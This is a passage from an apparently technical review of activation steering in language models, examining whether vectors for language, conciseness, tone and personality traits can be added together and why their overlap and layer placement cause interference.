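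The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only two pairs of attributes, and any other difference between the pairs could explain the result equally well. One possible explanation is token count, since the overlap between language and conciseness was higher for languages that need more tokens for the same text. If conciseness is scored against the ordinary English answer, those languages also get lower scores for equally brief answers. Token counts could then produce both the overlap and the low scores, without either causing the other.

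The overlap also appeared in late layers, whereas the experimenters injected the vectors in the first half of the model. Each reported cosine compares two vectors from the same layer, but in Llama-3.1-8B the language vector is added at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. The relevant angle is between the conciseness vector and the change the language vector has caused in the residual stream by layer 14. One could find that change by running the model with and without the language vector and subtracting the two streams at that layer.

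Even if the directions were orthogonal at that point, their effects could still interact. In the neuron from the earlier example, ReLU(a + b − 1), a and b can be readouts along two orthogonal directions. Raising either one from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron inactive, but raising both activates it. Two vectors that each work alone can therefore have an additional effect when combined. Normalisation also makes the readouts depend on each other, though this effect is smaller.

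Within each model, Kang and colleagues also compared how much each language's score fell when they added a second vector. Larger drops tended to go with cosines further from zero. But the score for language alone combines language success and relevance, while the joint score adds a third part, so it can be lower even if the first two stay the same. If language success and relevance are both 0.9, the score for language alone is 0.9, and adding a conciseness score of 0.5 lowers it to 0.71.

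### When vectors overlap

Overlap clearly matters when we add two vectors at the same layer. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the cosines between vectors for five tones in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If we add unit vectors for "concise" and "expert", the sum extends only 0.55 along each, so each push loses almost half its strength. For "casual" and "empathetic", each push becomes 1.46 times as strong. Different lengths cause a similar problem, because the longest vector dominates the sum. For a different set of traits, the longest vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest.

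If the angles are known, adjusting the strengths can correct for this. To get 1 unit along both "concise" and "expert", one adds each with a strength of 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8. This kind of overlap makes the strengths harder to choose, but the directions can still be combined. It is harder to account for how the later layers respond.

Overlap between the vectors may not be the main obstacle. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports that making the vectors for personality traits orthogonal did not remove the effects of one trait's vector on the other traits, and could weaken the steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a substantial loss of effect from the same step. In that paper, the directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, so projecting one out of the other leaves 73% of its length. The discarded part may be what made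 the vector work. Both results are evidence against the simple form of the conjecture, although personality traits overlap much more than language and conciseness do.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trace the problem to how researchers compute the vectors. A vector for layer 14, for example, normally comes from runs without steering. If the stream has already been steered at layer 6, the activations at layer 14 differ from those used to compute the vector. Hoppe and colleagues therefore train each later vector on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. In Llama-3-8B, this gave stronger personality traits for a given loss of fluency than training the vectors separately. They say the method makes the vectors orthogonal, but the training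 they describe favors directions that still work after the earlier steering, and these need not be orthogonal to the earlier vectors.

### Mixed results and trained alternatives

Earlier attempts at adding vectors also had mixed results. According to Kang and colleagues' review, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) injected the sum of several behaviours' vectors as one vector, which mostly failed. Scalena and colleagues (2024) instead steered every attention head in all layers and managed to combine language, safety and formality in one model. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) added vectors at different layers and combined two constraints on the answer, also in one model and with a small set of prompts.

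The two successful studies did not inject a single summed vector, which may be why they worked. But the studies also differ in their models, attributes and ways of computing the vectors, and none isolates the cause. Scalena and colleagues come closest to combining a target language with a style. Their result shows that a model can produce both at once, but it doesn't rule out an interaction between language and formality, because steering at every layer can repeatedly correct what earlier layers have changed.

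Other researchers train the vectors to work in combination. Nguyen and colleagues (2025; also described by Kang and colleagues) learn a gate for each attribute that determines how strongly to apply its vector to each token. Their training objective also favours sparse, mutually orthogonal vectors. A simple orthogonality penalty for two vectors is λ⟨v₁, v₂⟩², the form that Miller and colleagues used for autoencoder features. Training then keeps an overlap only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. This is gentler than projecting one finished vector out of another, because both vectors can change during training to make up for what they lose.

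The method needs labelled examples and, as Ghasemi and colleagues point out, new training whenever someone adds an attribute. It also can't by itself show that combinations work because the vectors are at right angles, since the gates alone could reduce interference by applying two vectors to different tokens. Training the same gates with λ at zero and comparing the results would separate the two effects.
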